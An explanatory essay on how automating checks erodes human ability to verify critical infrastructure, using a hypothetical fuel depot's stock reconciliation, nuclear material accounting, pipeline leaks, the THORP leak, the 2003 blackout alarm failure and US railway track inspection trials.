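# Automation and the loss of human ability to check critical infrastructure

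## What does it take to check an automated system, and how can that ability be lost?

Critical infrastructure means the physical systems that a society cannot easily do without, such as railways, pipelines, power grids and fuel stores. For most of their history, the companies running these systems sent people to inspect and measure the equipment and record what they found. Software that reads sensors and compares records now does much of that work. It can be cheaper and more thorough than a human inspector, but it can also be wrong. When it is, someone has to notice, and the people best able to do so usually learned how by doing the work that the software has taken over.

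A hypothetical fuel depot shows how the problem arises. The depot receives diesel by pipeline, stores it in eight tanks and pumps it into road tankers. Every morning, workers used to climb each tank, lower a weighted steel tape through a hatch and read the depth of the fuel from the wet mark. They also took the temperature, because diesel expands when it warms, and looked up the volume in a table made for that tank. Some years ago the depot fitted a level gauge in every tank. Software now reports the stock as correct if the change in the tanks matches the difference between the fuel metered in from the pipeline and the fuel metered out at the loading bay. The morning rounds stopped. Two of the people who did them still work at the depot, and both retire next year.

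Physical inspection means checking the plant itself by looking, measuring or sampling on site, as a worker does by lowering a tape into a tank to measure its level. Automated reconciliation uses software to check whether records and sensor readings agree with one another. They can agree and still be wrong about what is in the tank. Suppose the gauge on Tank 4 has read two centimetres too high since a technician fitted it. A worker with a tape would find the error in ten minutes, but the software may miss it because it compares changes in level, and a constant error can cancel out of that calculation.

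The tape reading is independent evidence, meaning evidence about the plant that does not come from the sensors, data or model being checked. Whether evidence is independent depends on the error being checked for. A worker who dips Tank 4 and then looks up the volume in the same table that the software uses has independent evidence about the gauge but not about the table. If the tank floor has sunk and the table is out of date, both volumes will be wrong in the same way. Gan and Gan (2026) give a similar warning in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* about a human reviewer and a second AI model that both rely on the same faulty reference material. Removing one checker does not prove that the remaining checks are independent.

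Verification capacity is an organisation's ability to detect a specified error in an automated system without relying on that system. The error must be specified because a depot may be able to find a faulty gauge but not a faulty table. Gan and Gan use the term only for human expertise, and treat the evidence that survives the loss of a checker as a separate quantity. The wider definition suits the depot better, since even an expert cannot detect an error without access to the tank.

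The ability to check also includes accepting sound readings. A worker who declared every gauge faulty would catch the one on Tank 4, but the reports wouldn't show which gauge was actually faulty. Checkers therefore have two error rates. The miss rate is the share of real errors they fail to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items they flag.

### What a checker needs

Checking the stock figure at the depot takes skill. An experienced worker knows to wait after a delivery until the surface has settled before reading the tape, and can tell when a reading is odd enough to repeat. The worker also needs current knowledge of the plant, such as which tanks took fuel overnight and which valve the contractors replaced last week. Access is necessary too, which means permission to climb the tank and a calibrated tape. The worker needs independent records, such as the old dip books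 and the certificates for the tank tables, because a single measurement often means little without earlier ones to compare it with. Finally, the worker needs the authority to say that the stock figure is wrong and to have loading stopped while someone finds out why.

Researchers who study the oversight of AI have arrived at much the same requirements. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions under which a person can reliably reduce a risk. The person must have an action available that would avert the risk (causal power), be able to carry it out (self-control), know that the risk is imminent and what to do about it (epistemic access), and want to do it (fitting intentions). Skill, current knowledge and records belong under epistemic access, while authority and access to the tank belong mostly under causal power. The condition about intentions is easy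 to forget, but a worker who expects to get in trouble for delaying a tanker may not meet it.

Authority is perhaps the easiest requirement for organisations to grant only on paper. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. A depot creates this illusion when it asks a clerk to sign off the software's daily report but gives the clerk no measuring tape and no right to stop loading.

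### How the ability goes

Skill decay is the decline of a skill through lack of use. The two remaining workers at the depot have not dipped a tank for years, so their readings would probably be worse now than they were. How much worse depends on the kind of skill and the length of the gap.

The younger staff joined after the rounds stopped and never learned to dip a tank, so they have no skill to lose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same two problems among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks with little human direction. Practised users can lose skills, and people who use an agent from the start may never build the foundation that experts have. A refresher course can remind a former gauger of what they once knew, but a newcomer needs the whole apprenticeship and someone to teach it.

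When skilled staff leave, an organisation loses the people who could teach the skill as well as the skill itself. Gan and Gan treat future capacity as the current capacity that survives plus whatever new practice and training have begun to add. When the two gaugers retire, the surviving capacity falls to almost nothing within a year, and nobody is left to teach new staff. Switching the software off would not bring the skill back. *AI Debris* (2026), which deals with what failed AI systems leave behind, points out that organisations often expect human abilities to return once a system has gone, but may find themselves short of skilled staff and their tacit knowledge. Deskilling is the loss of skill in a workforce because machines do the work, whether people forget, leave or never learn.

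An organisation can also lose its ability to check a system while every employee remains fully skilled. The depot might weld the hatches shut to cut vapour losses, throw out the dip books in an office move, or contract out the calibration of the tank tables to the firm that supplies the software. Each decision looks routine, and testing the staff would not reveal that the depot had lost the ability to check.

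Two other conditions also let errors go uncaught, but they have different causes. The first is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid and miss what it fails to flag, even when one has the skill to notice it. For example, one of the old gaugers dips Tank 4, gets a figure two centimetres below the one on the screen, and concludes that he must have misread the tape. He had the skill to catch the error but trusted the screen over his own measurement. Gan and Gan, drawing on earlier reviews, note that the bias affects experts too and that training and instructions have not prevented it, so a course in tank dipping would be the wrong remedy.

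The remaining condition is not having followed the situation. A gauger back from three weeks' leave does not know that contractors have re-routed a pipe between two tanks, and so misinterprets a correct measurement. Psychologists call this a loss of situation awareness. The gauger can regain it within hours by reading the log and walking the site, but a lost skill does not return that quickly.

A fairly simple trial at the depot could tell these apart: workers measure with a tape while the screen is covered. Someone who had merely been deferring to the software will measure well, someone whose skill has decayed will measure poorly, and someone who had lost track of the plant will do well after a morning to catch up. Gan and Gan propose a more formal version, in which the same people judge comparable cases with and without the automated aid.

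### Taking over and auditing

Takeover means running a system by hand after its automation has stopped, while auditing means checking a system that still appears to work. People who say that staff can "step in if the system fails" tend to treat these as the same job. When the depot's screens go dark, everyone knows it, and the staff take over by opening valves by hand and writing paper tickets for the drivers. In an audit, someone has to find out whether the stock report is correct even though the screens are working and the report shows no problems.

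Gaube and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between "handover" and "error detection", and consider error detection more demanding. That seems right for the depot but is less clear for an aircraft, where a pilot who takes over may have seconds to act. The two jobs require different abilities. Someone taking over needs the skill to operate the plant, often under time pressure, but knows from the stoppage when to begin. An auditor usually has more time but gets no such signal, so needs a reason to look, independent evidence to look at, and the standing to contradict a system that everybody else believes.

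A depot can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Its staff might rehearse an outage every spring and successfully load tankers by hand while the gauge on Tank 4 still reads two centimetres high. The hardest case for an auditor is a silent failure, a fault in a checking system that gives no sign that the checking has stopped or gone wrong, so nobody knows to take over.

### Bainbridge's ironies

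*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of how automation weakens the human abilities it depends on. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers may consider human operators unreliable and try to remove them, but designers also make mistakes, which are a major source of operating trouble. Designers also automate only what they know how to automate, which leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks. The two main ones are monitoring the automatic system and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

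Bainbridge first considers what happens when an operator has to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new output level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. These physical skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent years watching a screen may now control the process like an inexperienced one. It is then hard for the operator to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own misjudged action. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

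Diagnosis raises a similar difficulty, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only through use and feedback on whether it worked. Classroom teaching does not stick without practice. Bainbridge's most relevant observation for the depot is that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day. She reported some concern, without giving figures, that those plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If so, an automated plant's early record makes it look safer than it is, because the people monitoring it learned their trade before the software arrived. The plant will look safe for about as long as they stay.

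She adds that operators need a picture of what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process. Someone suddenly called in has no such picture and must act on minimal information.

Experiments on vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore monitor the system, and Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until they are beyond control.

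Her last and most radical argument is that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Companies install the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to accept or reject them.

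That conclusion is too strong for the depot. Bainbridge was thinking of a person trying to follow the computer's decisions as it made them. The worker with the tape doesn't need to follow the software's reasoning, because he compares its answer with the tank, and he can do so an hour later. Independent evidence makes an otherwise impossible task feasible, as long as somebody can still collect and read it.

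Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible, though she conceded that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

She based her argument on other people's experiments, and later evidence has supported parts of it. Strauch's 2017 tribute, which borrows her title *Ironies of Automation*, cites work by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automated one. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, considered the problems she raised still unresolved. How far these problems extend to software that compares records is less certain. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation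 Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* with office processes in mind. They expect that office workers, too, will come to rely on the system and lose knowledge of the process through inactivity. But they infer this largely from research on people controlling complex technical systems, and offer it as a proposition for others to test.

### Braverman's deskilling

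In sociology, "deskilling" usually calls to mind a different argument, from Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). His central case is Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management. Starting in 1880, Taylor spent twenty-six years running tens of thousands of metal-cutting tests, and condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best settings for a job. Machinists then had to follow instructions instead of using their own judgement. Braverman drew three principles from this. Management gathers the workers' knowledge, keeps the thinking for itself (he called this the separation of conception from execution), and uses its monopoly of knowledge to control each step of the work.

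For Braverman, the loss of skill serves to make labour cheaper and easier to direct, whereas at the depot it is a side effect that no manager intended. Taylor's machinists lost command of their craft, but the firm kept the knowledge in its planning office, where someone could in principle still tell a bad setting from a good one. At the depot, nobody in the firm will know how to dip a tank after the last two gaugers retire.

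## What can automated reconciliation detect, and what does it miss?

Once the two gaugers retire, the software's stock report will be the only check on how much diesel the depot holds. The report relies on one calculation, which determines most of what the software can and cannot detect.

### The balance equation

At the end of each accounting period, say a week, the software works out the residual, which is the difference between the stock that the records predict and the stock that the gauges show:

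residual = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose the tanks hold 9,000 m³ at the start of the week, the pipeline delivers 5,000 m³ and road tankers take away 6,000 m³. The tanks should then hold 8,000 m³. If the gauges show 7,970 m³, the residual is 30 m³, roughly one road tanker's load.

This doesn't yet mean that 30 m³ of fuel has gone missing, because every measurement is slightly wrong. The standard error of a measurement is the typical size of its error. Say the gauges measure the total stock with a standard error of 5 m³, at the opening and again at the closing, and each flow meter has a standard error of 0.2% of the fuel that passes through it. That makes 10 m³ for receipts and 12 m³ for shipments. If the four errors are independent of one another, their squares add up, and the standard error of the residual is

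√(5² + 5² + 10² + 12²) = √294 ≈ 17 m³

A residual of 17 m³ in either direction is therefore ordinary in a week when nothing has gone wrong. A common rule is to raise an alarm only when the residual exceeds three standard errors ("three sigma"), or about 51 m³ here. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this rule will produce a false alarm in about one of every 370 weeks when nothing has gone wrong. A threshold of two standard errors would catch smaller losses, but it would also produce a false alarm about every 22 weeks, and someone at the depot would have to investigate each one.

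A steady loss of 30 m³ a week is below the three-sigma threshold. Measurement noise will sometimes push the residual over it, but the weekly test still misses a loss of this size nearly 90% of the time. Over twelve weeks, the chance of at least one alarm rises to about three in four. But the week after an alarm would probably look normal, and a busy manager could easily dismiss the alarm as noise.

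Adding up the residuals works much better. After twelve weeks the missing fuel comes to 360 m³, while the random errors have partly cancelled. The intermediate stock readings drop out of the total because each week's closing stock is the next week's opening stock. The remaining errors come from the first and last stock readings and twelve weeks of metering. Their combined standard error is about 55 m³, and the alarm threshold is about 164 m³, less than half the loss. A depot that tested the running total every week would have about a 98% chance of catching the loss by the seventh week, when 210 m³ would be missing.

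All this assumes that a meter's error one week is unrelated to its error the next, but real meters often repeat their errors. A worn meter that reads 0.2% low this week will probably read 0.2% low next week too. If each meter's error stays the same for all twelve weeks, the errors add up as steadily as the loss does, and the threshold has to rise to about 563 m³ to keep false alarms equally rare.

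| Test at the depot | Standard error | Alarm threshold | Fuel lost | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 17 m³ | 51 m³ | 30 m³ | Missed |
| Twelve weeks, fresh meter errors each week | 55 m³ | 164 m³ | 360 m³ | Caught |
| Twelve weeks, same meter errors throughout | 188 m³ | 563 m³ | 360 m³ | Missed |

More weeks of data won't remove a constant error in a meter. Someone has to check the meter against a standard that doesn't share the error, for instance by running fuel through the meter into a vessel of known volume.

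The sum also fails if the closing stock isn't a real measurement. If the data link to the gauges drops out, the software may fill the gap by taking the opening stock, adding the metered receipts and subtracting the metered shipments. The residual will then always be zero, even if a thief has emptied a tank. An auditor who sees a residual of exactly zero several weeks running should be suspicious, because real measurements contain random error.

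### Data reconciliation and the chi-square test

A refinery or a chemical works has hundreds of meters and tanks, and many balances that ought to hold at once. Engineers deal with these through data reconciliation, which means adjusting all the measurements just enough to make every balance close. The usual method is weighted least squares. It finds the adjusted values that satisfy the balances and make the following total as small as possible:

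sum over all measurements of (measured value − adjusted value)² ÷ (standard error)²

Dividing by the squared standard error makes the method adjust the readings of unreliable meters much more than those of reliable ones. The depot has only one balance, so the method divides the residual in proportion to the squared standard errors. If the residual is 30 m³, it raises shipments by about 14.7 m³, lowers receipts by about 10.2 m³ and shifts each stock figure by about 2.6 m³, which makes the books balance. If the 30 m³ had leaked into the ground, the adjusted books would show it as small metering errors, and anyone who saw only those books would find no loss.

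Engineers therefore test for gross errors before they trust the adjusted values. A gross error is one too large to be ordinary measurement noise, such as a broken meter or a leak that the balance leaves out. The test uses the minimum value of the total above. If there is only ordinary noise, this value follows a known distribution, the chi-square, whose shape depends on the number of independent balances. For the depot's single balance, the value is 30² ÷ 294, or about 3.1. Noise alone would exceed 3.84 one time in twenty, so the loss passes even this fairly strict test. A residual of 60 m³ would give 12.2 and fail.

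The same calculation extends to any number of balances. The measurements form a list y, the balances form a matrix A, and the squared standard errors form a matrix Σ. The residuals are r = Ay, and their covariance is V = AΣAᵀ. The adjusted values are y − ΣAᵀV⁻¹r, and the test statistic is rᵀV⁻¹r.

A failed test doesn't identify the fault. With one balance, a receipts meter that reads 60 m³ too high looks the same as a 60 m³ leak. To tell them apart, the depot needs redundancy, meaning more measurements than the minimum needed to work out the state of the plant. The pipeline company has its own meter at the other end of the delivery line. If that meter shows 5,000 m³ and the depot's shows 5,060 m³, the depot's meter is probably wrong. If the two agree and the tank balance is still 60 m³ out, the problem is probably in the tanks or at the loading bay. The extra meter must be a separate instrument,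 because a second screen connected to the first meter would always show the same reading.

### Errors that leave no residual

Power grid operators use a closely related calculation called state estimation to infer the voltage and phase at every substation (the state, x) from many imperfect readings (z), mostly of power flows. In the simplified linear version, z = Hx + e, where the matrix H gives the readings that each possible state would produce and e is the measurement error. The estimator picks the state x̂ that best fits the readings, and the operator then checks the residual, z − Hx̂, because a large one suggests bad data.

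Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this test has a blind spot that no choice of threshold can remove. Suppose the readings contain an extra error of the form Hc, where c is any change in the state. The best-fitting state then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the leftover becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is what it was before. The error Hc is exactly the change that the readings would show if the grid really had moved by c, so nothing in the readings can separate the two. Liu and colleagues had deliberate tampering in mind, but the algebra applies just as well to an honest mistake.

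The depot measures its opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock, but the true closing stock follows from the other three quantities, so the four measurements provide only one check. Many errors can pass it. For example, the gauge on Tank 4 reads two centimetres too high. If the tank has a floor area of 500 m², this adds 10 m³ to both the opening and the closing stock. The two errors cancel, so the depot could run the cumulative test for a decade without finding the fault.

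A shared conversion error does more damage. Suppose someone enters a wrong factor in the software, and it overstates all four volumes by 1%. In a week when the fuel truly balances, the calculation would be 9,090 + 5,050 − 6,060 − 8,080. The result is still zero because every volume is overstated by the same proportion, but the depot has 80 m³ less fuel than its records show.

Independent measurements catch some of the errors that reconciliation misses. Dipping Tank 4 once would reveal an error that ten years of reconciliation could not. The depot wouldn't have to dip every tank every morning. How many it should sample depends on how rare an error it wants to find.

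### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear plants have used the balance equation for decades. Governments that promise not to build nuclear weapons agree to account for their uranium and plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the accounts. The equivalent of the depot's residual is called material unaccounted for (MUF), which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as the beginning physical inventory plus increases, minus decreases, minus the ending physical inventory.

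When a plant handles countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and the IAEA treats any other value as a sign of a problem to investigate. When it handles powders or liquids, the agency expects some MUF because of measurement error, and an apparent gain (negative MUF) can occur as easily as a loss. According to the glossary, a well-run plant should be able to close a balance with a standard error of 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for plutonium fabrication, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for separately stored waste. These figures come from operating experience in the 1970s.

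With a standard error of one per cent, a reprocessing plant that handled 1,000 kg of plutonium between two stocktakings would have an error of 10 kg and a three-sigma threshold of 30 kg. Inspectors generally regard 8 kg as enough for one nuclear bomb, so they could not reliably detect the loss of a bomb's worth from the balance alone. Shorter accounting periods and cumulative totals of MUF can only partly solve this problem, for the same reasons as at the depot.

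The agency supplements the balance with inspections, seals and cameras. A balance period runs from one physical inventory to the next. The plant's operator measures the material at each inventory, and IAEA inspectors verify that inventory during the stocktaking or soon after it. Between visits, seals and cameras help to show whether anyone has moved material that the inspectors have already measured. If a seal is broken, the agency verifies the material itself, because a broken seal doesn't prove that anything is missing. The glossary counts the people who measure, and their qualifications and training, as part of a plant's measurement system, along with the scales and the calibration standards. By that definition, the depot gave up part of its measurement system when it stopped training gaugers.

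### Leaks from pipelines

A pipeline is harder to check than a tank because nobody can dip it and the amount inside keeps changing. DNV's *Pipeline leak detection* describes mass balance as one of the oldest computer-based methods of detecting leaks. It starts from the rule that whatever flows in must either flow out or accumulate in the pipe. Fuel compresses when the pressure rises and expands when it warms, so a section can take in more than it delivers for some time without leaking. The simplest systems, which Oil & Gas Journal's *Method gives realistic analysis of leak-detection systems* calls "line balance", ignore these changes and compare only the meter readings at either end. Better systems estimate the contents from pressure and temperature readings along the line, so errors in those sensors also affect the result.

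These systems have no single detection limit. The *Fact Sheet* from the US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), defines sensitivity as the ability to detect a leak of a certain size within a set time. It warns that small leaks take the longest to detect and that some may always stay below the threshold. The American Petroleum Institute's standard 1149 gives a method for predicting the limit on a particular line. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the method uses the uncertainties of the physical measurements, much as the depot calculation does.

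As a rough example, suppose a line carries 20,000 m³ a day, with a meter at each end that has a standard error of 0.2%. Even if the contents of the pipe stay constant, the daily residual has a standard error of about 57 m³, so a leak must reach about 170 m³ a day, or 0.85% of the flow, to trigger a three-sigma alarm. The operator could lower the threshold, but DNV points out that companies must investigate every alarm and may have to shut the line down to do so. Averaging over a longer period reduces random errors but delays the warning, and it does little about a meter that is always wrong in the same direction.

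In August 2020, people reported gasoline odours in a nature preserve near Huntersville, North Carolina, and responders traced them to the Colonial Pipeline, where a fatigue crack had opened. The North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality's *Colonial Pipeline Spill* estimates the release at 2 million gallons, or about 7,600 m³. Colonial had a leak detection system covering the site, as E&E News' *Giant N.C. spill shows gaps in pipeline safety* reported, but the regulator had set no standard for what such a system should detect. On the imaginary line above, a leak of 100 m³ a day would usually pass the daily test and would reach the Huntersville total in eleven weeks.

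The Twin Oaks pipeline in Pennsylvania leaked jet fuel for at least 16 months and contaminated household wells. Residents complained to the operator, Sunoco, about the smell as early as September 2023, but Sunoco didn't find a leak at the time (Insurance Journal, 2025). The fuel was escaping from a sleeve fitted to the pipe in the mid-1990s, and 44 similar sleeves may be at risk. The regulator said Sunoco's "apparent inability to effectively detect the leak" may have made the damage worse (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In May 2025 the regulator and Sunoco signed an agreement on corrective work along all 105 miles of the line (PHMSA, *USDOT Issues Safety Order for Upper Makefield Township Pipeline Leak*, 2025).

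The smell was independent evidence, but it took well over a year to have an effect. Even a better balance could not have warned anyone about the sleeve before it leaked, because a flaw produces no residual until it leaks. To find such a flaw earlier, a person or a machine has to inspect the metal, as the machines that railways run along their track do.

### The leak at THORP

At Sellafield in north-west England, reconciliation found a fault that physical checks should have caught months earlier. The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant, or THORP, dissolved spent nuclear fuel in nitric acid to recover the uranium and plutonium. The plant weighed the liquor in tanks hung from the ceiling of a sealed cell before separating the two metals. One tank swayed in use until the pipe feeding it broke from metal fatigue. About 83 m³ of highly radioactive liquor ran onto the cell floor, and at least eight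 months passed before anyone knew. Nobody was hurt, and the steel-lined cell held all the liquor.

The operator's board of inquiry and the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator at the time, both investigated the leak. Livens and Bodel draw on the regulator's report in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*. They note that in its safety case, the document in which an operator argues that its plant is safe, the operator promised that staff would detect such a leak within days. Staff were supposed to watch a level gauge in the sump (the low point where a leak would collect) and sample the sump for uranium every three months.

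The gauge showed a normal level while the liquor stood deep around it. Livens and Bodel blame a stuck float, which came free when someone tapped its tube. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), a summary of the board's findings, attributes the false reading to a low air supply, probably the result of earlier maintenance. In both accounts, the instrument had been unreliable for a long time. It had spent 85% of its operating time since 2000 in a "low" alarm state, and staff had grown used to ignoring it. Maintenance workers checked its calibration but never had to prove that the whole instrument worked. Some of them were surplus electricians whom the company had retrained inadequately, and Livens and Bodel think dedicated instrument staff might have recognised the fault.

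Sampling also failed to alert staff to the leak. Workers obtained only one usable sample from the main sump between November 2003 and April 2005. Taken in August 2004, it contained 50 grams of uranium per litre, although the sump was designed to stay clean. According to Nuclear Engineering International's report on the board's inquiry, the computer link from the laboratory was down, so the laboratory faxed the result, and nobody typed it in until the leak came to light. Samples from a neighbouring sump contained 9 grams per litre in November and 61 in February, and no one acted on either figure. Different teams were unsure who was responsible for the results, and some of the staff who might have looked at them had no training in the software.

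The plant's accountants compared the nuclear material that entered in the spent fuel with the amount recovered. They did this to meet Britain's non-proliferation commitments and had no role in watching for leaks. Their normal margin was ±0.45%. A batch of fuel processed in July and August 2004 showed a discrepancy of 0.59%, which caused little concern. On 17 March 2005, nearly seven weeks after the end of the next batch, they noted a discrepancy of 3%. An independent check confirmed it, but people blamed a mistake in a complicated calculation, and the plant kept running. In mid-April, further results showed discrepancies of 3.9% and 9%, the latter twenty times the normal margin.

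Managers then asked for a camera inspection over the weekend of 16 April. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the operations managers didn't know why and put it off until after the weekend. The plant shut down on 19 April, and the next day the camera showed the liquor. By then the accountants had calculated that about 19 tonnes of uranium were missing, in about 85 m³ of liquor. Livens and Bodel give 22 tonnes, along with 160 kg of plutonium. At the liquor's usual strength of 250 grams of uranium per litre, 83 m³ would hold about 21 tonnes, so the accountants' estimate was close even though they hadn't seen the cell.

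The balance worked at THORP because it didn't depend on the sump gauge, which read normal while the floor was flooded. The routine physical checks had lapsed, and the accounts were the independent evidence of the error. But the figures could take more than a month after a batch ended, and they couldn't show where the uranium had gone. Everyone the board interviewed had also assumed that a loss on that scale must be a paperwork error, because THORP was a modern plant with welded pipes. Another leak at the plant, found in 1998, had gone unnoticed for years in much the same way. An internal inquiry made 28 recommendations, most of them about the sump instruments and sampling, but the company kept no formal record of how far it had carried them out.

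### The alarm that stopped in August 2003

At THORP people ignored many warnings from the instruments, but at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, the warnings stopped and nobody in the control room noticed. On 14 August 2003, at about 14:14, the program that alerted operators when a line had tripped or a reading had gone out of range got stuck in an endless loop, with no sign that it had failed. The North American Electric Reliability Council found in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* that FirstEnergy ran no regular diagnostics on the program, and that its computer support staff didn't know about the failure for at least 40 minutes. When two of the servers also failed later, the support staff restored them without fully testing the critical functions, and they didn't tell the operators.

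The grid itself was still within its operating limits. The first 345,000-volt line to fail after touching a tree went out at 15:05:41, according to the official chronology cited by BTW Media. That was some 51 minutes after the alarms had failed. Two more major lines followed. With no alarm to warn them, the operators "took no action" that might have contained the trouble, according to the official finding quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The blackout spread across eight US states and Ontario and cost $6 billion or more by some estimates.

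The dead alarm didn't cause the blackout by itself. BTW Media objects to accounts that reduce the event to a software bug, and points to failures of planning, maintenance and coordination as well. In *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also criticised FirstEnergy for not routinely using software to work out what would happen if it lost another line. It separately criticised the company for having no procedures to keep operators continually aware of whether their monitoring tools were working.

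An alarm list can be blank because the grid is healthy or because the alarm program has crashed. Similarly, a residual of zero can mean that the depot's fuel balances or that the software generated the closing stock figure without a measurement. If the alarm program had sent a test alarm every few minutes, a missing test alarm would have warned operators of the crash. Operators could also have compared the alarm screen with live line readings from another source, or telephoned a substation, but they would have needed a reason to doubt a blank screen.

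## Does automated inspection find more than human inspection? The case of railway track

Unlike the depot's reconciliation software, track inspection machines measure the rails directly as they travel along the track. Automation therefore has a better chance of outperforming human inspectors here than it would with a stock report. US railroads have been comparing automated and human inspection since 2018.

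On busy main lines, US rules require a qualified inspector to check the track twice a week. Inspectors sometimes walk, but they often ride in a hi-rail truck, a road vehicle with extra wheels for running on rails. The railroads want to do fewer of these inspections and more automated ones.

### What the machine measures

The usual machine for automated track inspection is a track geometry measurement system, which records the shape of the track. It measures the distance between the rails (gauge), the difference in height between them (crosslevel) and how sharply that difference changes along the track (warp). It also measures how far each rail deviates from its proper line, sideways (alignment) or up and down (profile). Older versions need a crew, while newer ones ride unattended on ordinary trains. All of the largest US railroads use these systems, according to *Automated Track Inspection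 Technologies* (2023), a report to Congress by their regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA).

A track geometry machine measures the shape of the track, so it can find damage only after that shape has changed. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017) describes a place where water had washed away the stones under the track, apparently because a drainpipe had separated. At least one human inspector noticed the problem, but the geometry machine didn't detect it. The rails would probably have sunk in time, and the machine might then have found the fault, but the risk of a derailment would have been growing in the meantime.

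Trains move from one track to another at turnouts. The part of a turnout where one rail crosses another, called a frog, can make the gauge reading jump when nothing is wrong. The railroads' own trade group, the Association of American Railroads (2025), accepts in a fact sheet that people are best at inspecting frogs, turnouts and vegetation. Railroads also use ground-penetrating radar, laser scanners and cameras, but in 2023 FRA considered these less proven than visual inspection. It added that no combination of the available machines could detect every defect covered by its track safety rules.

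### The railroads' case

People also miss many faults, some of which are hard for anyone to see. In February 2026 a commuter train derailed outside Toronto's Union Station, where the screws on nine ties in a row were loose, missing or degraded. Metrolinx, the agency responsible for the trains, found that inspectors can't reliably judge by eye how firmly a screw still holds, as CityNews reported in *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026). Metrolinx measured the track's geometry only once a year, and the train derailed before the next test.

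An inspector may also have too much track to check and, unlike a machine, can get tired on a long shift. Three people died when an Amtrak train derailed near Joplin, Montana, in 2021. According to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*, federal investigators concluded that an inspector for BNSF, the railroad that owned the track, had probably missed defects because of his workload.

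Between 2018 and 2022, six large railroads ran trials in which they used geometry machines more often, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) suspended some of its rules so that they could make fewer visual inspections. MxV Rail, the trade group's research arm, pooled the results. The Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety* (2025), a submission in support of the railroads, reports that defects on the trial routes fell 92%, from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles inspected. Derailments caused by main-line track fell from 11 a year to three, none of them due to the kinds of defect the machines target. Partway through the trials, the FRA (2021) told Congress that no trial route had had a geometry-related derailment.

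BNSF went furthest. After a 28-month trial, it obtained a waiver (permission to depart from the normal rules) and from February 2021 kept making fewer visual inspections on two routes. In a later request covering three territories, summarised in the Federal Register (2025), BNSF claimed "substantial improvements" in defect rates since before the waiver. According to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours the technology, FRA had resisted extending the arrangement to more track, but a federal appeals court found its reasons "arbitrary and capricious".

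Norfolk Southern cut its visual inspections to two a month during its trial and asked to do the same across its network. FRA refused in 2022. It accepted that the trial had succeeded on its own terms but said that fewer inspections would introduce "a certain amount of risk". ITIF (2022), a technology think tank, replied that any change involves some uncertainty, so a regulator applying this standard could never approve anything. The complaint is fair, but the risk also depends on what the machine can't detect.

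The railroads expect automated inspection to improve maintenance as well as detection. In its petition for a national waiver, the Association of American Railroads (2025) argued that railroads relying only on visual inspection fix a defect only once an inspector can see it. Repeated measurements can show the gauge widening over several months, so a crew can repair the track before it violates any rule.

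Fewer inspections may also mean fewer injuries, because inspectors work on live track. MxV found that inspectors spent about a quarter less time on the track after visits dropped to one a week, but this measures exposure to danger rather than injuries. In the letter that granted the national waiver, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) asked railroads that claim this benefit to show a link between fewer inspections and fewer injuries to inspectors, not train crews.

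### What the defect figures count

The 92% drop measures the condition of the track, not how many defects the machines found that people would have missed. Some of the drop may come simply from running the machines more often. Suppose 100 miles of track develop three geometry defects a month, and the railroad repairs each one as soon as the machine finds it. One run a month would find three defects per 100 miles tested. Ten runs a month would find the same three defects over 1,000 miles of testing, or 0.3 per 100 miles. The track would still develop defects at the same rate, but trains would run over each one for days instead of weeks, which is a gain.

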